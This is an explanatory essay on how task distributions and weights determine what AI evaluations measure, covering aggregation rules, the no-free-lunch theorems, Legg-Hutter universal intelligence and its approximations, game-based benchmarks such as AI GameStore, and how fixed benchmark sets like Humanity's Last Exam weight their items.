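# What an AI evaluation with a task distribution measures: tasks, abilities and sampled benchmark items

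## Items, weights and the average score

To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system, evaluators give it work such as exam questions, programming problems or games, score each result, and usually combine the scores into one number. A task distribution is the set of weights that determines how much each piece of work counts toward that number. Two evaluators can give the same questions to the same two systems and rank them in opposite orders, without either making a mistake, because they weight the questions differently. Often nobody has chosen the weights deliberately. For example, taking a plain average over 500 questions gives each one a weight of 1/500.

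### The parts of an evaluation

Authors use "task", "problem", "exercise" and "instance" with overlapping meanings, so this section first defines its terms. An item is one concrete question, problem, game or environment that an evaluator gives to a system and scores. The task space, M, is the set of all items that could come up. The task distribution, p, assigns a weight to every item in M, and the weights add up to 1. The result, R(system, item), is the system's score on the item. Since a system may answer the same question differently on two attempts, and graders make errors, evaluators usually use the expected result, E[R], the average over many attempts at the same item.

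*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates these parts with mazes. An item is one maze, defined by its width, height, wall layout and goal position. M contains every maze that those settings can produce. The distribution p might give more weight to mazes that have a solution, or to mazes within a certain range of sizes. R could be 1 if the system reaches the goal within a time limit and 0 otherwise, so that E[R] is the system's success rate on that maze. Burden also notes that p may reflect how often each kind of item occurs naturally, or a decision to concentrate on the items that matter most.

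What remains is to turn many results into one. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a text that grew out of a 2014 lecture and from which Burden's notation descends, sets three ways of doing so side by side:

- average case: the sum, over every item in M, of p(item) × E[R(system, item)]
- worst case: the lowest E[R(system, item)] of any item in M
- best case: the highest E[R(system, item)] of any item in M

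The average only makes sense if the results share a scale. If results on one item range from 0 to 1 and results on another from 0 to 10,000, the second item will dominate the average unless p gives it a tiny weight. Hernández-Orallo does not always count this as an error (both might be sums in euros), but evaluators usually have to normalise R before averaging.

Worst-case and best-case scores depend only on M, not on p. In another of Burden's examples, a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur has an excellent best case and a dreadful worst case, if each opponent counts as a separate item. An engineer who cannot tolerate a single failure will look at the worst case. But Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that adding a single hostile item to M lowers the worst case to the result on that item, however well the system does elsewhere. Few people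 set out to report a best case, though Hernández-Orallo suspects that researchers who pick the test problems for their own method sometimes do so in effect. Compromises such as the median, or the level that a system reaches on all but a tenth of the total weight, depend on p as well as M.

Majumdar proves that, for a finite M, requiring a good average under every possible p, instead of choosing one p, is equivalent to requiring good performance in the worst case. An average cannot fall below its lowest component, and a distribution that puts all its weight on the system's weakest item makes the average equal to that item's score.

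### When the weights decide the ranking

Suppose M contains routine items and hard ones. Model X has an expected result of 0.95 on every routine item and 0.20 on every hard one. Model Y's expected results are 0.85 and 0.50. If q is the routine items' share of the weight, X averages 0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) and Y averages 0.85q + 0.50(1 − q).

| How the evaluator aggregates | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
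|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 80% routine | 0.80 | 0.78 | X |
| Average, 75% routine | 0.7625 | 0.7625 | tie |
| Average, 50% routine | 0.575 | 0.675 | Y |
| Worst case | 0.20 | 0.50 | Y |
| Best case | 0.95 | 0.85 | X |

X scores 0.10 higher than Y on each routine item and 0.30 lower on each hard one, so their average scores are equal when 75% of the items are routine. An evaluator who chose 80% routine items would rank X first, and one who chose 70% would rank Y first, even though the models are the same. The weights can change the ranking only because each model is better on one kind of item; if X were ahead on both, it would rank first under any weights.

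Majumdar draws a stronger conclusion about fragility, but overstates it a little. The argument concerns a standard that requires a system to reach some threshold on all but a small share, δ, of the weight. If the system falls short on any item, moving slightly more than δ of the weight onto that item makes it fail the standard. The paper describes this as failure under "arbitrarily small" changes of distribution, but the proof requires a change larger than δ. The effect on an average of results between 0 and 1 is also limited, since moving 5% of the weight can shift the average by at most 0.05. In the table, a shift of that size wipes out X's lead because the lead was only 0.02.

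Hernández-Orallo writes that M and p together "configure what we are measuring". If either changes, the resulting score measures something else, even if the benchmark keeps its name. Hernández-Orallo also requires the pair to represent either a task or an ability. A task is a kind of work defined by what the system receives and what counts as success, and many items belong to it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions. An ability is a property of a system that allows it to perform well across a range of tasks.

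The requirement is much easier to meet for a task. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and an evaluator who lists them all with equal weight has a fair representation of two-digit addition. The same list would represent numerical reasoning poorly, because that ability should also show in estimation, word problems and much else. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Burden separates the two because a measure of what a system is capable of should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard items changes. In the example, that change lowered X's average from 0.80 to 0.575. Inferring an ability from results on items is complicated, and psychologists began to work out how to do it for human test-takers.

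### Defining the quantity and choosing the items to run

M, p and R define a quantity that doesn't depend on which items anyone has run. It has a definite value even if M holds billions of items and nobody will ever run them all. The sampling procedure is the rule an evaluator uses to choose a few items to run in order to estimate that value, and Hernández-Orallo insists on keeping this rule separate from the definition.

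The obvious rule is to draw items at random according to p. With 80% of the weight on routine items and money for 100 items, that gives about 80 routine items and 20 hard ones. But the evaluator may prefer to run 50 of each to learn more about the hard ones, then multiply the average on routine items by 0.8 and the average on hard items by 0.2 and add the results. For model X, the estimate still comes out near 0.80. If the evaluator forgets the weights and simply averages all 100 results, it comes out near 0.575, which is a good estimate of the average under equal weights but not under p. Running more items would not correct this error, because it comes from the weights rather than from chance in the draw.

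One bad rule, which Hernández-Orallo considers, is to run the items with the largest weights first and stop when the budget runs out. This covers as much of p as possible within the budget, but everyone can predict which items will appear, so developers will tune their systems to them.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The ranking of X and Y depends on the weights, and comparing them on every possible problem with equal weights would not separate them. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, for machine learning, in the 1990s, and then a version for search and optimisation with William Macready.

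The smallest example comes from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, using only the results from earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the remaining one. This is because each past can continue in two ways, tasty or not tasty, and the rule's prediction is wrong for one of them. If the eight histories have equal weight, every rule has an average error of 1/2, whether it predicts that a run of tasty breakfasts will continue or that it will end.

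For optimisation, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the precise conditions. A problem is a function that assigns a value to each point of a finite search space, and the values too come from a finite set. The algorithm learns about the function only by visiting points and seeing their values. It never visits a point twice, and its performance depends only on the sequence of values it has seen. Under these conditions all algorithms have the same average performance, on every measure of performance, if and only if p gives equal weight to any two functions that differ merely in where their values sit. Equal weight on all functions is one way to satisfy this; *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls the general condition block uniformity. (Hernández-Orallo lists an infinite M among the conditions, which does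 not fit these theorems. In infinite domains free lunches may or may not appear, depending on how one extends the result.)

A search for a prize hidden in one of four boxes illustrates the condition. The four possible problems differ only in which box holds the prize. If all four are equally likely, every order of opening the boxes finds the prize after 2.5 boxes on average. Changing only the weights can make one strategy better than another. If the prize is in the first box half the time and in each of the others a sixth of the time, opening the first box first takes 2 boxes on average, and leaving it until last takes 3.

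Wolpert derives the theorem from a formula that closely resembles the average-case score. The probability that an algorithm reaches a certain level of performance is a sum over all problems, where each term is the problem's weight times a number that describes the algorithm's behaviour on it. An algorithm does well when it is strong on the problems with the most weight. It follows that when all problems have equal weight, any advantage on one set of problems comes with an equal disadvantage on the rest. Methods therefore cannot be compared without a distribution over problems, and one method can be better than another over all problems only if some problems have more weight than others.

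The uniform distribution is not neutral, though. Suppose a true-or-false exam has ten questions and all 1,024 possible answer keys are equally likely. Every way of filling in the sheet then averages five correct answers, and knowing the subject doesn't help, because the key has no connection with the subject. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics of the theorems, make the same objection in general. They argue that weighting all possible labellings of unseen cases equally assumes that past cases carry no information about new ones, and therefore that learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all learners come out equal under that assumption.

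There is also evidence that the problems people work on are not distributed this way. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) compares data drawn from a uniform distribution, virtually none of which can be compressed significantly, with real datasets, which compress very well. Compression exploits regularities, which learners also need. Igel and Toussaint examine the conditions under which the theorem holds. If the functions in some application never change as steeply between neighbouring points as their values would allow, then shuffling those values can produce functions outside the set, and weighting the functions in the set equally no longer makes all algorithms equal. They also show that a distribution picked at random satisfies the theorem's condition with probability zero. This second result is weaker evidence because nobody picks a distribution at random, but the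 argument from steepness applies to a great many practical problems.

Wolpert has two replies to this. The first is that the theorems use a uniform distribution as a tool without recommending it, and that pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not by itself show which algorithm suits it, because a non-uniform distribution could favour either one. The second is a further theorem, which shows that algorithms are also equal when averaged evenly over all possible distributions. The first reply seems right, and it counts against the idea that "real problems have structure" settles an argument about two particular systems. The second is less persuasive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that nobody has justified even weights over distributions either. They fall back on a weaker claim that needs no even weights: for every learning algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation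 in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. That is compatible with one algorithm beating another everywhere that they differ, and they cite prediction problems studied by Gordon Belot in which this happens, although no method is best.

Much of this dispute is about whether anyone can justify a distribution over all possible problems. Some researchers try to weight every possible environment, usually in favour of simple ones. Most evaluators can use p just to specify which items they care about (the target distribution), without a theory of how the world generates problems, and can defend their choice by reference to their own circumstances. A firm whose records show that nine in ten of its cases are routine has a reason to prefer model X, which would average 0.875 to Y's 0.815, while a firm whose cases are half hard has an equally good reason to prefer Y.

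## Weighting every possible environment

A firm can take its weights from its own records, but researchers who want to measure intelligence in general have no such records, and some have tried to derive M and p from mathematics. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that acts. They then take the widest range they can, which is every environment a computer program could describe.

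An environment is an item that lasts for many rounds. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The agent has to work out this rule from the rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, which puts all the results on one scale.

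### Complexity as a weight

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would exceed 1. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. Most strings of that length have no pattern, and no program much shorter than the string itself can print them. The programs run on a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it on that machine.

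The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(agent) = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K(environment)) × V(agent, environment)

V is the agent's expected total reward. The weighted sum of V over environments is an average-case score with p = 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. However, the weights may add up to less than 1, which shrinks every agent's score by the same factor.

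| Complexity in bits | Weight of one environment | Number that together weigh as much as one 5-bit environment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 32,768 |
| 50 | about 1 in 10^15 | about 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 | about 4 × 10^28 |

Suppose one agent earns 0.1 more than a second agent in a single 10-bit environment. To make up the difference, the second agent would need to earn 1 while the first earns 0 in about 100 different 20-bit environments.

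Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone continues with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and continues with 58. They argue that a good test should, on average, reward agents for preferring the simpler explanation. This is why they weight by an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. The two can differ, because a very complex environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

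The formula gives plausible results in the cases they work through. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because many environments contain some regularity it can pick up. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. This is not evidence for the measure, because AIXI by definition maximises expected reward under these same weights.

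Hernández-Orallo defends weights of this kind by arguing that physical laws, processes and living creatures generate the problems we meet, so patternless problems are rare. The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply under such weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Even someone who accepts the razor can doubt that it determines how fast the weights fall. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit because a bit has two possible values. Weights of 4^(−K) would also favour simple environments, but a 10-bit environment would then count about a million times as much as a 20-bit one, instead of about a thousand times.

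Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no program can compute K for every string. However long someone searches, a shorter program may still be running and may eventually print the string. But researchers have built working tests from these ideas.

### The C-test and the AIQ test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter's measure. The test-taker sees a series of letters and has to continue it. A generator produces the series by running programs in a minimal programming language. The difficulty of a series is based on Kt, Leonid Levin's variant of K. Kt is the smallest sum, among programs that produce the series, of a program's length and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. The sum is 13 for a 10-bit program that runs for 8 steps, and 18 for an 8-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps. Kt is computable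 because a search can stop running any program once its sum exceeds the smallest found so far.

Every series must also be "unquestionable", meaning that all programs of about the lowest complexity agree on the next letter. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this condition. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if a appears once and every later letter twice. The two rules are about equally short.

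The C-test's designers also gave it to people. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports preliminary results in which people's performance correlated with the computed difficulty and with their IQ test scores, and very few answers were right from difficulty 8 upwards. The correlation with difficulty is more interesting because the difficulties came from a formula, not from data on test-takers. But the results cover a narrow range of difficulty and a single kind of problem. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports the criticism that the C-test's environments are passive, so an agent never has to act to learn. The C-test uses complexity to place items on a scale of difficulty, but an evaluator still has to decide how much each level should count.

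Computing the difficulties takes a lot of processing. For a program of 15 symbols, the C-test required running more than two trillion programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid this calculation by sampling programs at random. If a coin flip decides each bit, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). A plain average of the agent's rewards over programs drawn this way therefore gives simple environments more weight without computing K. An environment's weight comes from all the programs that produce it, though the shortest contributes the most. They named the resulting measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

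Their reference machine runs BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, to which they added a ninth that writes a random symbol. Each program takes the agent's actions as input. Its first output symbol is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and its second is the observation. One further bit determines whether all the rewards have their signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

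Legg and Veness tested several agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent came last. Above it were an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation), and finally MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, in first place. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. So even with M and p fixed, the ranking depended on the length of the episodes.

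AIQ averages over only some environments, because Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round or contained no instruction to read or write. Both rules are sensible, but each changes M. In a sample of 200,000 programs that passed, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols did nothing very interesting, and by 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

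### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. In defence, Legg and Hutter cite the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a suitable translating program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever the string. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines.

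An added constant is harmless when K itself is the quantity of interest, but here the weight is 2^-K, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight. Suppose agent A earns 1 in environment E and 0 in environment F, and agent B does the opposite. On one machine E takes 10 bits and F takes 13, so E has eight times the weight and A leads. On another machine the two lengths are swapped and B leads by the same margin, though each complexity has changed by only 3 bits. A change of 10 bits would change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

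*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, however foolish. They then construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to that policy and gives no reward after the first deviation. They give this environment a weight of one half and spread a very small weight over all the environments in their usual proportions. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new weights are as universal as the old ones. But an agent now almost never gains by deviating from the policy, and the policy scores as close as one likes to the highest score that any agent can reach. AIXI, when built for one set of weights and scored under another, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest.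 Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped to define, is "entirely subjective".

They chose these weights to cause trouble. The proof shows that universality alone is not enough to defend the measure, but it doesn't show that two machines people would actually use must disagree about two agents people would actually build. Someone has to say which machines are reasonable, and nobody has found a good general answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only machines for which a short translating program exists on some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

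Legg and Veness accept that bad machines exist, but reply that a simple and natural one should give sensible results. BF was the first machine they tried, and they got qualitatively the same results after changing the number of symbols on its tape or swapping the order of reward and observation. This is only mildly reassuring, because these are all variations on one machine and the agents were so unequal that many tests would have ranked them in much the same order. They also note that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will do well on any machine if it can first train on sample environments, but this doesn't help much in comparing weaker agents.

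### Environments that do not separate agents

An environment in which all agents earn the same reward adds the same amount to every score, so whatever weight it has is wasted when the purpose is to compare them. Legg and Hutter's environment that always pays in full is one of these, and a program of three or four symbols can hardly be very different. Leike and Hutter show that the problem can take over completely. They describe a universal machine that scrambles the agent's first m actions with random bits, so that all agents who live for m rounds get exactly the same score. (They call this machine unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer.)

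The AIQ experiments show roughly how large the problem is on an ordinary machine. Legg and Veness sampled more heavily from groups of programs where the agent's results vary most, then reweighted the results to keep the average correct. When they tested one of the Q-learning agents, this cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%. The procedure saves computing time, but it cannot make the differences between agents any larger, because the uninformative programs keep their full weight in the average.

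*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a related complaint that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while the score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below. The first claim is true because there are only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits. The second depends on the machine, and it fails on Leike and Hutter's scrambling machine with m = 100, where every environment has a complexity above 100. Even on ordinary machines, longer programs each have less weight but there are more of them, and Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 symbols or more still had a significant share of the total.

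Researchers can restrict M to a class of environments that is easier to handle. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did this in 2011 with small worlds of three, six or nine states, random connections between the states, and rewards and punishments that moved along a fixed random path. They estimated each world's complexity by compressing a description of it. People did no better in these worlds than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people, in which case the result is better evidence about the chosen class than about human intelligence. Majumdar makes the general point that if someone narrows the class of tasks until a system can master it, the restriction determines what the claim of mastery means.

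Another response is to keep the range wide and change the weights. Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and colleagues proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution in 2011, in *On More Realistic Environment Distributions for Defining, Evaluating and Developing Intelligence*. They object that under many reference machines the chance of meeting another agent is almost zero, although animals and people developed their intelligence largely among other animals and people. In their distribution, which is inspired by evolution, environments contain other agents, and agents that succeed become more common in later environments. Capable competitors and partners therefore get far more weight than they would if weights depended only on program length. This seems a better description of where intelligence is useful, but the proposal leaves many details open, and they concede that nobody could compute the distribution.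 For practical use, they suggest building tests in stages and filling each stage's environments with agents that passed the previous one.

Legg and Veness also consider a complex reference machine that closely resembles the real world, but reject it for their first tests as too difficult to develop. In 2026 Hernández-Orallo did something similar with a new version of the C-test, which uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are prompts in ordinary language. A prompt's length is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's probabilities, given the part of the series already shown. The logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes replaces running time. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" would be an extremely long program in BF, but it is short on this machine because it consists of common words and the model already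 contains information about the countries.

Twelve language models took the new test, and the rank correlation between an item's computed difficulty and their performance on it was −0.79. This is good evidence that the scale works for such models, which have learned from much the same human writing as the reference machine. The scale still depends on the choice of machine, since another language model would assign somewhat different lengths. But there is now a stated reason for the choice, which is to measure complexity as it appears to someone who shares human culture.

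### Weighting games by human culture

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) take their distribution from human culture in *AI GAMESTORE*. Their M contains every game that people could design for people and that some people could learn and enjoy. Their p is the probability that people create such a game and spread it. They call this pair the "Multiverse of Human Games" and contrast it with universal distributions, which put most of their weight on games that nobody would build or want to play. They argue that games are miniature versions of real activities and that people prepare for the world by playing them, so a system that learns all of these games as well as people do must have the abilities that people need.

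This is not neutral, since it aims at human-like intelligence. The link between p and useful abilities is also weaker than the argument implies. A skill that nobody enjoys practising will have little weight in the distribution, however much people need it.

Nobody can calculate this p either, so the researchers sampled from popular games. They took the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, which they count as 7,500 games, and added 500 independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games. (The first figure is exactly 100 × 5 × 15, so it appears to count a game again for each chart it was on.) They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each game was playable within a few minutes, had a numerical score, could run in JavaScript and needed no extensive knowledge of that particular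 game, which left 100 games. Another language model wrote a new version of each, and the researchers played these versions and had the model correct the faults.

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes each, giving about eleven players per game. Seven models also played, with the game pausing every second while the model chose its next moves. Ying and colleagues expressed each result as a percentage of the median human score on that game, raised any result below 1% to 1%, and took the geometric mean over the 100 games. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5% of the human median (8.26% in a more detailed table), and the differences between the top six models were not statistically significant.

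Few games had results near 8.5%, so the figure is easy to misread. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. If a model with a geometric mean of 8.5% scored nothing on 35 of 100 games, its geometric mean on the other 65 would be about 27%. The mean also depends heavily on the floor of 1. With a floor of 0.1, the same results would have given about 3.8%.

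These 100 games are far from representative of the space that the argument is about. Ying and colleagues mention chess, Go and the Olympic Games as products of human play, but their sample consists of casual digital games, played with a keyboard for two minutes. They acknowledge that the sample covers only a limited region and that narrative, simulation, real-time strategy and quiz games are under-represented. The filter for specialised knowledge excludes poker, which would surely have a large weight in any distribution based on how widely games have spread.

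The researchers also rated what each game demands of a player. The main demand is coordination in space and time in 39 games, visual processing in 17, planning in only four, social reasoning in one and memory in none. This mix affects the result, because the models averaged 15.5% of the human level on the visual games and 3.6% on the planning games. The geometric mean over all the games in this breakdown is about 7.3%. It would fall to about 5.8% if the seven groups (six kinds of main demand, and games with no single one) had equal weight, although one group contains a single game.

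Newer systems have since replaced the seven models. In an updated version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 using the agent program Claude Code scored 12.46% on the ten public games, compared with 5.91% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up. Both the model and the software around it had changed, and ten games give a very rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the older model ran from about 2% to 17%.

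Results on other games suggest that models have improved a lot since then. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when it came out. Later in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Slay the Spire, a commercial card game, is closer to what the AI GameStore samples. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that models barely won at all at first, but within months won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. These results can't be converted into AI GameStore scores because the items and weights are different, but today's best models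 would probably score far above 8.5% on it.

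## Fixed problem sets and the distribution they imply

Most people who build benchmarks write or collect a fixed set of items and report the plain average of the results, without starting from a theory of all possible environments or a model of human culture. With n items, each has a weight of 1/n, and a subject's weight is its share of the set. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to *ReThinker* (2026), 45.23% of HLE's 2,158 text-only questions are about mathematics and 10.29% about biology or medicine. On these questions, a model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics gains about 4.5 points overall, while the same improvement in biology and medicine adds about one. HLE's organisers wanted to emphasise mathematics, but the exact share depended on which questions people submitted and which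 passed review.

If M is just the list, the score is exact apart from variation between attempts, and 100% is a valid score even for a system that has memorised all the answers. But few people care about the list itself. They read a score on HLE as evidence of performance on expert academic questions in general, which makes the list a sample from a much larger M. How well it represents M depends on how the items were selected.

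### How items get into a set

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 found 2,189 candidates, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept 445 and recorded how each benchmark worked. A second reviewer did the same for a random 46 of the 445. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

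| How designers chose items | Partly or entirely | Entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a task space and pick items within it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: select from a larger collection by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: use data that is readily available | 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a task space and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 27.0% figure for convenience sampling may be too low. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues give it as the share of benchmarks that used the method, but their results section counts it in addition to the 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, which would bring the total to 39.3%. The 17.1% figure includes stratified sampling, where designers divide the task space into groups and draw tasks from each.

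Designers who reuse an existing problem set also adopt the weight it gives to each kind of problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's results on them would not predict its results on the same problems with larger numbers. Adding more items doesn't necessarily help. In 47.5% of the benchmarks, designers added synthetic examples to make the set larger, but adding ten variants of every question doesn't change the proportions between topics.

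Ease of marking also affects which tasks benchmarks include. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used exact matching, which accepts only answers identical to the official one, for at least some of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. HLE's organisers banned open-ended questions to make marking easier. Marking open-ended work can be slow. When OpenAI had professionals compare pieces of work for its benchmark GDPval, each comparison took over an hour.

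Designers wrote at least some new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks. This gives them more control, but the weights then depend on who writes the items and how they are rewarded. HLE's organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. This is a good way to collect hard academic questions, but it will produce few about practical trades such as plumbing.

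### The objection to "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no fixed set can measure progress towards something as general as understanding language or recognising objects. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a hall for tall things, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

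Researchers treated ImageNet and GLUE as general benchmarks. The designers of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took their categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. The labels range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. The designers of GLUE, a suite of English language tasks, collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. The eight or nine that remained all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences.

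Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They argue that designers who wanted to measure a general ability would choose tasks systematically, or from a theory of that ability. In their view, a larger set would not solve the problem. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined jobs and studying broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis.

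A finite problem set can represent a much larger population of tasks if its items are sampled properly, just as a poll of a thousand voters can represent millions. The criticism of ImageNet and GLUE is convincing, but it does not apply to all fixed problem sets. GLUE's designers had not defined the population they were sampling from. If they had, they could have drawn a representative sample, although a population is much harder to define for "language understanding" than for translating weather reports.

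Fixed sets also have uses that don't depend on representing everything, and Raji and colleagues do not deny this. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to share data and a neutral scorer, which let them test an idea every hour instead of twice a year. Before the US government's FERET database of faces, few face recognition researchers reported results on a shared set of images, so nobody could compare their algorithms properly. Arbitrary weights do little harm in such comparisons if one method is better on nearly every kind of item.

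ImageNet is evidence that progress on an arbitrary problem set can carry over to other work. Raji and colleagues accept that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without it, and deep learning has spread far beyond photographs. But researchers found this out by trying the methods elsewhere, and they could not have learned it from the ImageNet scores.

### Comparing benchmarks with the labour market

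When designers haven't stated a target distribution, someone else can choose one and measure how far the items depart from it. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, using the US labour market as the target. They studied the 72,342 items in 43 benchmarks for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

Their categories came from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. One set divides work by domain into 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it into 41 skills, such as getting information. GPT-5 listed every category each benchmark item belonged to. To save money, the researchers mapped only 10,288 items, drawing batches of five from the larger benchmarks until further batches added almost no new categories. Human annotators agreed with about nine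 in ten of the mappings they checked.

Most of the benchmark items fell into the "computer and mathematical" job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the items were in management, where 88% of the work is digital, and 0.3% were in legal work, where 70% is. The items mainly tested getting information and working with computers, and few involved dealing with other people.

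The coverage figures look better, at 56.5% of domains (13 of the 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). A category counts as covered if at least one item belongs to it, so coverage depends on M but not on p. A benchmark with 999 programming items and one legal item covers law as fully as a benchmark with 500 of each.

The measured concentration also depends partly on how the researchers sampled items. They took 300 of the 16,833 items in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, and 300 of the 2,294 in SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real programs. Pooling all 72,342 items would have given different proportions. But nobody uses the 43 benchmarks as one exam, and the broad finding that benchmark designers have concentrated on programming is hard to doubt.

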